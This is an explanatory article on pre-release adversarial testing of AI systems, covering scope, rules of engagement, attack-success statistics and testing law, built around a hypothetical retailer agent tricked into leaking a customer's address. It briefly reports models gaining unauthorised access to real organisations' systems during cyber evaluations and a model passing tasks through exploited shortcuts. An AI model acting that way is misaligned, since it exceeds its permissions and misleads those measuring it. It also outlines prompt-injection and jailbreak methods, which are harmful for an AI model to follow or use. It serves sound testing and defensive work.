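# Pre-deployment adversarial testing of AI systems: scope, rules of engagement and responsibility for unfixed flaws

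## What adversarial testing before release is, and who takes part

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to learn how that can happen. Companies do it before release so that the results can still change what they ship. They can retrain the model, add filters, limit what it may do, or withhold it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* gives the official US definition, a structured search for "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the term more narrowly as evaluation by third parties, as one part of a wider programme of software testing. This excludes a company's own staff, which seems a mistake, since they do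 so much of the work. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model.

The term "red teaming" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and in American Cold War simulations red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified computer systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recounts this history and complains that the practice, which once questioned the whole plan, has mostly narrowed in AI to looking for flaws in models.

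In a hypothetical case, a retailer puts a customer-service agent on its website. The agent is a language model rented from another company, with tools to look up orders and addresses in the retailer's customer database. A stranger opens a chat and says he is picking up a parcel for his wife. After a few friendly messages, the agent gives him another customer's home address.

### Benchmarks, adversarial tests and field trials

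A benchmark puts a fixed list of questions to a model and scores the answers. For the retailer, the list might hold a few hundred typical customer messages, including some plain requests for other people's data. An adversarial tester starts from a goal, such as getting somebody else's address, and changes the approach after every refusal. In a field trial, people use the product for their own purposes, without trying to break it.

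NIST (2025) ran all three kinds of test on the same applications in a pilot programme. One task was to discuss a television series without giving spoilers, which stood in for private personal data and other privileged content. In the benchmark-style test, the application received prewritten questions, such as a request for the plot of *Friends* up to a given episode. Red teamers tried to extract the endings, while field testers only wanted to learn about a show. On a ten-point scale where higher means riskier, one application scored 2.29 on the prewritten questions, 3.55 in red teaming and 4.29 in field testing. A meal-planning application showed the opposite pattern, with scores of 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80. Some of the difference comes from the scoring method, because the last two scores mix annotators' judgements with the testers' own impressions and the first does not, but a good result on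 one kind of test was still a poor predictor of results on the others.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes how automated methods blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking, and examines when an attack success rate (the share of attacks that work) counts as a measurement of safety. Running thousands of stored attacks and reporting the success rate is close to benchmarking. It is a good way to check whether old attacks still work, but finding new ones takes a person or a program that adapts.

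*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends both automated attacks for breadth and human adversaries for depth, followed by a stage called shadow mode, in which the agent works on real inputs while the operator blocks every outward effect. The retailer could feed the agent live customer messages and check its replies for leaked addresses without sending any of them.

### The model and the system around it

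The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. The system is the product that someone builds on the model, including the standing instructions, database connection, filters, login page and logs. In the retailer's case, the leak happens only if a stranger can manipulate the model and the database returns any record the model requests. A tester who has access only to the model can demonstrate the first flaw but can't observe the second.

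The environment a model runs in can greatly affect how well it resists prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as an instruction. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

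The later Opus 5 did far better, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but The Decoder noted that this result held only with a product feature called Auto Mode turned on. Protections also make a difference for ordinary misuse. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's own chat app, which adds safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them. A model therefore has no single failure rate, and a retailer that builds a product without the same protections learns little about its own exposure from a developer's reported rate of zero.

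### What a model can do, and whether the safeguards hold

Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access. Testers can examine what the model could do if all its safeguards failed, or test whether the safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes these as two stages. In a capability assessment, testers look for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as help with building a biological weapon. If the model has them, the developer adds safeguards, which are then tested in a mitigation assessment.

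The two need different versions of the model. Testers can't measure how much a model knows about pathogens if it refuses every question about them, so capability testers want a version that does not refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls this the pre-mitigation model and points out that training may not produce one, because developers often teach helpfulness and refusal together. In that case, developers have to build a "helpful-only" version for the test.

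Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short, and the finished model refused the tasks. The first result is more reassuring because it would still hold if the refusals failed, while the second shows only that the model refused what the testers tried. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the newer model's helpful-only variant was more capable than Opus 5 at the same kind of task, which makes the safeguards more important. Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5, working as an agent, refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison. That test left out the live product's additional safeguards, so quoting the result without saying so is misleading.

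For the retailer, capability is hardly in doubt. Any model that can read the database can print an address. Everything depends on the safeguards.

### Who takes part

The *developer*, called the "provider" in EU law, is the organisation that builds or trains the model. It knows how the model was made and how earlier versions failed, and only it can retrain the model or delay its release. It wants both to release the product and to have people trust it, and these aims can conflict as the launch date approaches. It usually cannot see the systems that customers will connect to the model, such as a retailer's database.

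The *deployer* uses the model in its own product or work. The retailer wants cheaper customer service. It knows its data, its customers and the permissions it gave the agent, and it can change the instructions, tighten the permissions or take the agent offline immediately. Unless it trains models itself, it cannot repair the model, and it knows only as much about the developer's test results as the developer chooses or is required to share. One company can be both developer and deployer, as Anthropic is with its chat app.

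Four kinds of testers take part. The developer's own staff know the system best and can take a finding straight to the people who can fix it, but their employer also wants to release the system. Contractors and other invited evaluators bring methods and expertise that the developer lacks, but they see only what their contracts allow. Anthropic, for example, engages crowd workers through data-work platforms for adversarial testing, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two specialist organisations, METR and Frontier Design, that tested the model before release. Government institutes can add knowledge of classified subjects, and some work under voluntary agreements, such as those OpenAI has with the US and UK institutes. Independent researchers choose their own targets, usually have access only to the public product, and may want to publish their findings, earn a bounty or warn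 the public. They also have the least protection if a company objects to what they did.

Of the four, only the staff work inside the organisation that can change the model. None of the four finds every flaw. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that results depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that the most dangerous attacks may be found only after release, when many more people are trying.

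The *affected public* means the people a flaw could harm, such as the woman whose address the agent gave away. She may never have used the agent. She knows better than anyone how a leak would harm her, but she can't change the product. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that such events let the public evaluate systems that companies have already built, but don't let it directly shape systems still in development. They also ask who gets to define a flaw. A retailer might consider one leaked address in ten thousand chats a good record, though a customer hiding from a violent former partner would disagree.

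### Why an AI flaw is not an ordinary software bug

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary bug permanently by finding and correcting the faulty code. The standard example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep typed text separate from commands so that the database cannot run the text as a command.

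David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of the cure for SQL injection. A model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's text in one stream and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it marks which part is command and which is data. Developers can train it to favour the operator's instructions, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but still possible.

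An AI flaw shows up with some probability, so the measured success rate of an attack depends on the number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces figures showing that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases when they had 15 attempts. For the best model from any other developer, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5%. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At the 17.8% that VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.6, success would be almost certain within 25 attempts, but the actual rate after 200 was 78.6%. Most likely, some scenarios gave way quickly while about a fifth held out through all 200 attempts. An average success rate can therefore hide scenarios in which a model is very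 vulnerable.

A tester who tries an attack once and fails has shown almost nothing about whether the system can resist it. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of AI systems, cites the criticism that most testing tools treat each run as an isolated event instead of aggregating results across many runs.

The flaw also affects a whole class of inputs. If the agent yields to a man collecting his wife's parcel, it may also yield to a worried son or a courier with a smudged label. David C warns against filters that block known attack phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. Majumdar and colleagues note that AI failures may transfer between models and systems, so a weakness that one retailer finds may also exist in the products of other companies that never tested for it.

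Developers can often shrink such a flaw without removing it. OpenAI reports that on its own tests for cyber jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its refusals), its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got through. Plenty of ordinary software also ships with known bugs, but people can usually agree on when an ordinary bug is fixed. With flaws like these, someone often has to decide what failure rate is low enough to count as fixed.

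The system around a model is often easier to fix than the model itself. David C relays a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under that rule, the retailer's agent could open only the records of the customer who has logged in. A stranger could still persuade the agent to do almost anything, but it could not reveal anyone else's address.

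### One flaw, from finding to claim

Suppose a contractor tests the retailer's agent before launch and gets another customer's address in 6 of 200 conversations. The contractor writes up a *finding*, which records the messages, model version and settings in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the failure. The developer trains the model further, and the rate falls from 3% to 0.2%. The retailer could eliminate the problem by limiting the agent to the logged-in customer's records, but the rebuild would take two months and the launch is in two weeks. A named manager signs a *risk acceptance*, a note accepting the remaining risk, and the retailer launches the system with a *known unfixed flaw*.

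Some time later, someone writes a script that makes a thousand attempts and gets two addresses, about as many as expected at a 0.2% success rate. One belongs to a woman who had moved house to get away from him. The flaw has now caused an *incident*, and she brings a claim. The retailer blames the developer's model. The developer answers that it had warned the retailer, and that the retailer chose to give the agent access to the whole database. The contractor's dated report becomes evidence against anyone who read it.

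The test itself may have done harm before any of this. If the contractor worked on the live database, those six addresses belonged to real people who had not agreed to take part. The risk also exists outside this invented example. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes models that gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. What rules should bind a test, and who has the power to stop it? If a test finds a flaw and nobody fixes it, who is responsible for the harm, the company that built the model or the company that deployed it?

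## Setting the scope: what is tested, against whom and for which decision

Before anyone attacks the retailer's customer-service agent, someone has to write down what the testers will attack, which attackers they will imitate and what the results are for. This is the scope. What the testers may do, and when they must stop, belongs in separate rules of engagement. A short scope for the retailer might look like this:

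| Choice | Entry for the retailer's agent |
|---|---|
| Decision and owner | Whether to launch on 1 March; the head of customer service decides |
| System | The 10 February build: model version, standing instructions, order and address lookup, no memory between chats, all filters on |
| Attacker | A member of the public who knows a customer's name and email address, can write a simple script and will spend up to two days |
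| Harms | Disclosure of another customer's data; changes to another customer's order. Not covered: offensive language, theft of the model |
| Access | The public chat window and a log of database lookups; a second round with the filters off |
| Success criterion | Any part of another customer's record appears in a reply |

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside evaluators to state the claim they are testing, the content of the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods they used to draw out the behaviour, and how they checked whether the result is valid. The system includes the *harness*, the software that feeds the model prompts, gives it tools and retries failed steps.

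The other document is *Best Practice*, published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators state why they are testing, define what they are measuring and list what they leave out. They should also record the model version, the company hosting it, the settings, and whether the safeguards were on and why. Other recommendations are to preregister the test (fix the plan before collecting data) and report the uncertainty in the results. The document covers automated tests of what models can do and expressly excludes red teaming, but these recommendations apply equally well to an adversarial test.

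### The decision and its owner

*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from the AI Research Center, advises institutions to start by identifying the decision the evidence will support and naming the person who will make it. Otherwise, a test can produce a compelling report that nobody has to act on.

Testers know which evidence matters when the question is narrow, such as whether to launch this agent in March. But the answer soon goes out of date. If the retailer later lets the agent issue refunds, the earlier tests won't have covered that. A broad question, such as how the agent could harm anyone, makes sense early on, when nobody knows what to look for and there is still time to redesign. Two weeks before launch, it tends to produce a long list of oddities and no agreed way to weigh them.

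The decision a test informs also determines its set-up. OpenAI distinguishes claims about a model's capabilities, claims about whether safeguards hold, and comparisons between models. A comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, while a capability test needs the strongest set-up a capable user could plausibly build. GPT-5.5 did better on long cyberattack exercises when the harness condensed earlier steps so the model kept the relevant context. A standard harness without that feature may be fair to all the models but still understate what GPT-5.5 can do.

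Buyers often want to compare models, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* concludes that many comparisons of attack success rates do not compare like with like. A retailer choosing between two models should therefore run its own test on both instead of comparing the developers' published rates.

### The exact system

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company's risk. Auditors may look at the well-behaved flagship product and miss an internal tool with broader permissions. They may test a configuration that differs from the live one, or that changes a week later when someone relaxes a filter. They may also find each component safe on its own when the assembled product isn't.

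*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), in which Microsoft's red team draws on its own work, also supports a wide scope. It describes the aim as imitating real attacks on end-to-end systems. The main argument for a narrow scope is that findings have to be reproducible, and testers can't reproduce a failure in a product that keeps changing. The retailer can get most of the benefits of both by freezing one complete build, including the database connection, and writing down which later changes would void the result. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state such conditions and to lapse when the conditions no longer hold.

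The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5 did not establish how well the model's final safeguards worked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration issue in the deployed version kept the institute from verifying the final set. Its strong evidence therefore applied only to safeguards that OpenAI had since changed.

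Even a model's name can be too vague to identify what is being tested. The International Network warns that hosting companies may serve the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision, which can change how it behaves.

### The attacker

OpenAI recommends matching the test to the adversary. If a developer claims that its safeguards resist experts, experts should attack them with a defined budget and whatever tools they would build. In the GPT-5.5 test, the UK institute's team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the jailbreak in place from turn to turn and applied it to each request. If the testers had only typed prompts by hand, their results could have supported a claim only about attackers who do the same.

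The budget also affects the results of capability tests. In the institute's cyberattack exercises, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A score from such a test is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

An excessive testing budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is. The retailer learns little if specialists take a month to extract an address that a thief could get more easily elsewhere. But it should plan for the most determined attacker it can realistically expect, who is probably not a professional hacker. A man looking for a former partner may keep trying for days, and he already knows her name, birthday and old address. A tester who starts without such details would underestimate what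 he could find out.

OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a successful attack as well as the success rate. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt costs ten cents, a success costs about $10 on average, which is cheap for anyone determined to find someone's address.

### The harms, and how instructions steer testers

Brundage and colleagues want audits of leading developers to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They found that company policies only partly cover social effects. But a small team that tries to cover everything will cover most of it badly, so the retailer is better off testing properly for two harms and listing the rest as untested. An easy way to catch harms the team didn't plan for is to ask testers about them, as NIST's ARIA pilot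 did with a questionnaire that included harmful results outside the assigned scenario.

The wording of the assignment matters. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, examples and definitions of harm. For an experiment, they had a language model rewrite each of five real instruction sheets, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the testing company Gray Swan and the UK institute, for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed one also named instructions for making the poison ricin.

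This produced 45 sets of instructions. A model wrote 100 attack prompts from each set, refined them with a standard automated method and tried them on five openly available models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model judged the responses, and no human testers took part.

Overall, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the vaguest instructions, 16.1% with the middle level and 17.3% with the most detailed, but the effect of detail varied by category. More detail lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harm, while for psychological harm the most detailed instructions succeeded most often, at 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the most detailed ones 5.3%. Feffer and colleagues think that naming something like ricin triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids.

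Medium-length instructions had a lower success rate (14.9%) than short ones (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that explicitly defined the harm succeeded less often than those that did not (15.1% compared with 18.7%). A typical change in the kind of harm named shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31). If testers find few harms of some kind, their instructions may be part of the reason.

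The results on examples and definitions are less certain than those on detail, because the examples and definitions came with the five original sheets, and other differences between the sheets may explain the results. A leading proprietary model, used first as attacker and then as target, produced the same patterns, but human testers might respond differently. Dropping definitions of harm on this evidence would be a mistake, because whoever scores the results still needs them. It would be safer to give several testers differently worded instructions and report the wording along with the success rate.

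### What the testers can reach

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With *black-box* access, testers send queries and see the outputs. With *grey-box* access, they also get a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and can train it further on their own data. *White-box* access gives them full access to the internals.

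The public chat window is the right main setting for testing the retailer's system, since outsiders will have no other access. But it is poorly suited to learning what the model would do if the safeguards failed, because filters can hide that behavior and query limits can prevent testers from making enough attempts for a reliable estimate. The most common resulting error is to report that the model can't do something when it only refused. Access to the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, helps testers distinguish refusal from inability.

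Wider access costs more and exposes trade secrets, so a developer has some good reasons to limit it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tie how much confidence readers may place in an audit to how long it lasts and how much access the auditors have. Their cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Time | Access | Cost | What auditors may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
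| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals, all safeguards removable, decision records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models; any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion among several parties |
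| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered the upper two levels not yet feasible. The levels describe audits of whole AI companies. Few retailers would pay for such an audit, but a retailer can ask which level its model's developer has reached.

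It should also ask for a list of what testers could see and change, which is more useful than a label like "black-box" or "grey-box" because the labels are used inconsistently. At AAL-1, for example, "black-box" access includes the model's raw scores for possible next words, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* would class as grey-box.

### The success criterion

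*Agentic Security* (2026) initially appeared to have found a large number of successful jailbreaks. When people read the responses, most were refusals that the automatic scorer had misclassified because they quoted the harmful phrase.

A scorer that flags some harmless responses can greatly overstate the success rate when few attacks succeed. Suppose a share *r* of attacks succeeds, and the scorer catches a share *c* of those but also flags a share *f* of the harmless responses. The share of reported successes that are real is *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*). *Agentic Security* puts typical phrase-matching scorers at about *c* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, such a scorer catches 45 of them and adds 285 false alarms. It reports a success rate of 33% when the true rate is 5%, and only about one in seven of its reported successes is real.

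A criterion can also be too strict. If the retailer counts only complete addresses, it will miss a reply that gives a street and a postcode, which may be all a stalker needs. A looser criterion catches such replies, but someone must then sort out the false alarms. Either way, the retailer should write the criterion down before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to decide that an awkward case doesn't count. The International Network adds that evaluators should check automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample.

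The definition of success can greatly change a headline result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those results.

The ARIA pilot, which produced the spoiler and meal-planning scores in the previous section, was a fairly careful attempt to fix a criterion in advance. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, which 51 red teamers attacked in three scenarios between December 2024 and January 2025. They tried to extract television spoilers, get recipes that broke a user's dietary requirements, and make a travel planner confidently state falsehoods, such as directions for driving from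 San Diego to Honolulu.

Under NIST's written rule, an application violated its guardrail if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so it could not pass by refusing everything. That is a good rule for the retailer too, because an agent that never discussed an order would be secure but useless.

The rule fits in one sentence, but annotators found it hard to apply. They labelled 508 dialogues across all three kinds of test. The uncalibrated labels included 185 violations, 445 non-violations and 111 cases where the annotator could not decide. A smaller, calibrated set had 49 violations and 218 non-violations. (Calibration usually means that annotators first agree on how to apply a rule.) Violations made up 29% of definite verdicts in the uncalibrated set and 18% in the calibrated one. The two sets may cover different dialogues, so calibration may not explain the whole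 gap.

The travel planner scored 0.72 out of 10 for risk on prewritten questions and 2.88 in red teaming, so the choice of test mattered here too. None of these scores can serve as a launch approval, because NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme does not test for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. It has also consulted on a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon, which helps organisations fit tests to their own systems' risks and objectives.

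### What a clean result proves

Suppose the contractor makes 300 independent attempts on the retailer's agent and gets no address. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The contractor can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* attempts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

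That still allows up to 10,000 failures in a million similar attempts. At a failure rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one address.

In the earlier example, the agent still leaked in 0.2% of attempts after the developer retrained the model. A test of 300 attempts would produce no leaks 55% of the time. The contractor would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

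In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that to keep the chance of missing a harm below 5%, a tester needs 299 attempts if the harm occurs in one attempt in a hundred, 2,995 if it occurs in one in a thousand, and nearly 300,000 if it occurs in one in a hundred thousand. A test using all 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a popular benchmark, would miss a one-in-a-thousand harm 59% of the time. For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks developers should admit that no feasible number of clean trials is enough, and rely on other kinds of evidence.

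The stakes of the decision can also set the number of attempts. Suppose the head of customer service thinks it equally likely that the agent leaks in 1% of attempts, which would be unacceptable, or in 0.5%, which the retailer could accept. If a bad launch would cost 100 times as much as a needless delay, Kaur's formula requires 915 attempts without a leak before launch. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it requires 9,204.

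All these figures assume that attempts are independent, which they rarely are in practice. If the contractor's 300 messages are 25 variations on each of 12 ideas, even a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group makes them equivalent to roughly 88 independent messages, and the upper bound rises from 1% to more than 3%. If the attempts are independent but the scorer detects only half of the real leaks, the upper bound from 300 clean attempts is 2%.

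Adaptive attacks should be counted by independent trials, not by messages. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and repeating it independently requires someone else to start from scratch. Kaur calls confusing messages with trials the most likely way to misuse the arithmetic in the evaluator's favour.

One failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the testers know how good their method is. They can find out by trying it on a model known to have the flaw, such as the retailer's earlier version, which leaked in 3% of conversations. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure then divides the odds that the tested model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5.

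The bound is even less reliable for real attackers, who search for a weak spot and reuse it once they find it, rather than choosing attempts at random from the contractor's list. The UK institute's jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, yet someone who had counted only the failed attempts before its discovery could have reported a very low success rate for attacks. The 1% bound applies to the contractor's mix of attempts, and an attacker with a better mix may succeed far more often.

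The bound also applies only to the build that the contractor tested. If the retailer adds a refund tool, loosens a filter or moves to a newer model, the failure rate may change by an unknown amount. The 300 old attempts no longer bound it, so the retailer has to test again.

### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI red-teaming practice and asked what the term means. They concluded that gestures towards red teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk verge on security theater", a show of protection that reassures people without making them safer. They thought companies might still use red teaming effectively behind closed doors, and they drew up a bank of questions to guide future tests.

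*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* accepts that some scepticism is healthy and answers it with case studies of attacks on whole products. The case studies show that skilled teams find real flaws, which was never seriously in doubt. Kaur argues more convincingly that vague claims deserve the scepticism, but that a test with a stated number of trials, a stated criterion and a measured detection rate supports a definite claim. For common harms, a few hundred trials can support a useful one.

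*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends that the document fix the decision, the target and the standard of evidence, and leave the choice of attacks to the testers. This seems right, and it addresses some testers' worry that so much specification will make their work predictable. It also suggests that, before the retailer hires anyone, the head of customer service should ask which results would delay the launch. If none would, the test can't inform the decision, however good the testers are.

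## Writing the rules of engagement

The scope defines what the contractor will attack and why, but it doesn't give permission to attack. A contractor coaxing addresses out of the agent looks just like a thief to the retailer's security staff. The rules of engagement are the signed agreement that gives the contractor permission, which a thief lacks. They set out what the testers may do, what they must leave alone, whom they call in an emergency and when they stop.

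### The 2008 template

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), better known as NIST Special Publication 800-115, includes a template for rules of engagement, and nearly all of its structure also applies to AI testing. The guide covers ordinary computer security, including penetration tests, in which hired specialists break into a client's systems to find weak points. It is much older than today's language models, but GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a US government template for buying security tests, still lists it as a reference.

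| Part of the template | What it requires | What an AI test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Purpose, boundaries, assumptions, risks and ways to reduce them | Harms to people outside the company |
| Logistics | Every tester by name; hours, place and equipment | Model accounts; any automated attackers |
| Communication | Criteria for halting, a call list, a process for resuming | A contact at the model's developer; automatic stops |
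| Targets | Authorised systems and an "exclude list" of forbidden ones | Every tool and data source the model can reach |
| Execution | Allowed and forbidden acts; what happens to files the testers create | Limits on what the agent itself may do |
| Data handling | Rules for collecting, storing, sending and destroying test data | Dangerous outputs and working jailbreaks |
| Reporting and signatures | Contents and timing of reports; signatures of those accountable | Number of attempts as well as successes |

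The template also protects the testers by authorising acts that company policy normally forbids, such as breaking into a server. Scarfone and colleagues recommend logging every command with its time, partly so that testers can show they did not cause a crash. They also ask the parties to state forbidden acts unambiguously. Testers may depart from the rules only with specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed the rules or is in charge.

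AI red teams have been slow to adopt rules of engagement, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when the parties would write the rules, and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Researchers rarely publish their contracts, so AI red teams probably write such rules more often than the papers report.

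Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of cyber red teaming and adopt its rules, reporting practices and tools. Critics argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that borrowed procedures could impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues have the better case on rules of engagement. An attacker who wants someone's address will trick the AI agent or guess a password, whichever is easier, so one agreement has to cover both. But AI changes what goes into the agreement, because many of the harms fall on the public. Many flaws also have no known fix, so a record of a working attack stays dangerous for much longer.

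### The chain of authority

Scarfone and colleagues want at least the leader of the test team and a senior manager of the tested organisation to sign the rules of engagement. The manager's signature is of little use unless that manager controls what the testers will attack. The retailer's head of customer service can decide on the launch but probably does not control the customer database, so the executive responsible for the database should sign too.

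The retailer can permit attacks on its own website, instructions and database, but it cannot waive the developer's terms of use, which it accepted as a customer, or consent for a third party. Scarfone and colleagues advise that when part of a system sits on another company's network, the owner of that network usually has to consent in writing as well. Testing an agent can require consent from more owners than expected, since each tool the agent calls may connect to someone else's systems.

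| Planned act | Whose agreement the contractor needs |
|---|---|
| Persuading the agent to reveal an invented customer's record | The retailer, and the developer if its terms restrict such prompts |
| Flooding the model with requests | The retailer, the developer and any company hosting the model |
| Getting the agent to send a false instruction to the courier | The retailer and the courier |
| Opening a real customer's record | The retailer, which also needs a lawful ground under privacy law |

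An automated filter may block a test even when all the permissions have been signed. In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists red teaming and penetration testing among high-risk uses. It explains that only the context, meaning who does the work and under what authority, separates legitimate uses from harmful ones. Since its filters can't yet check that reliably, Anthropic expects to block such requests until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users. A contractor using Fable 5 to probe the retailer's website could therefore get refusals despite having every permission. Before the test starts, it is best to settle this with the developer and give it a list of the accounts the testers will use.

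### What authorisation does in law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. It left open whether a written policy can put an area off limits or only a technical barrier can.

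Anyone may use the retailer's public chat window, but the customer records behind it are meant to be off limits. It is unclear how a court would treat someone who obtained a record just by asking the AI agent for it. Written permission from the retailer largely removes that doubt for the contractor. The Act separately punishes intentional damage without authorisation, so the contractor should not treat permission to view test records as permission to delete them.

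Independent researchers have some protection even without a signed agreement. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That policy guides only federal prosecutors, so a company that has suffered enough loss can still sue, and the states have their own computer-crime laws.

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The attempt does not have to succeed, so even a prompt that the agent refuses could count. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control access of that kind or has consent from someone who is. A tester's consent must therefore come from someone with that entitlement and cover everything the tester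 does. Consent to read test records, for example, would not cover changing orders. Section 3 makes it a separate offence to impair a computer through unauthorised acts, even recklessly. The Act has no general defence for good-faith research, which makes written consent especially important in the UK.

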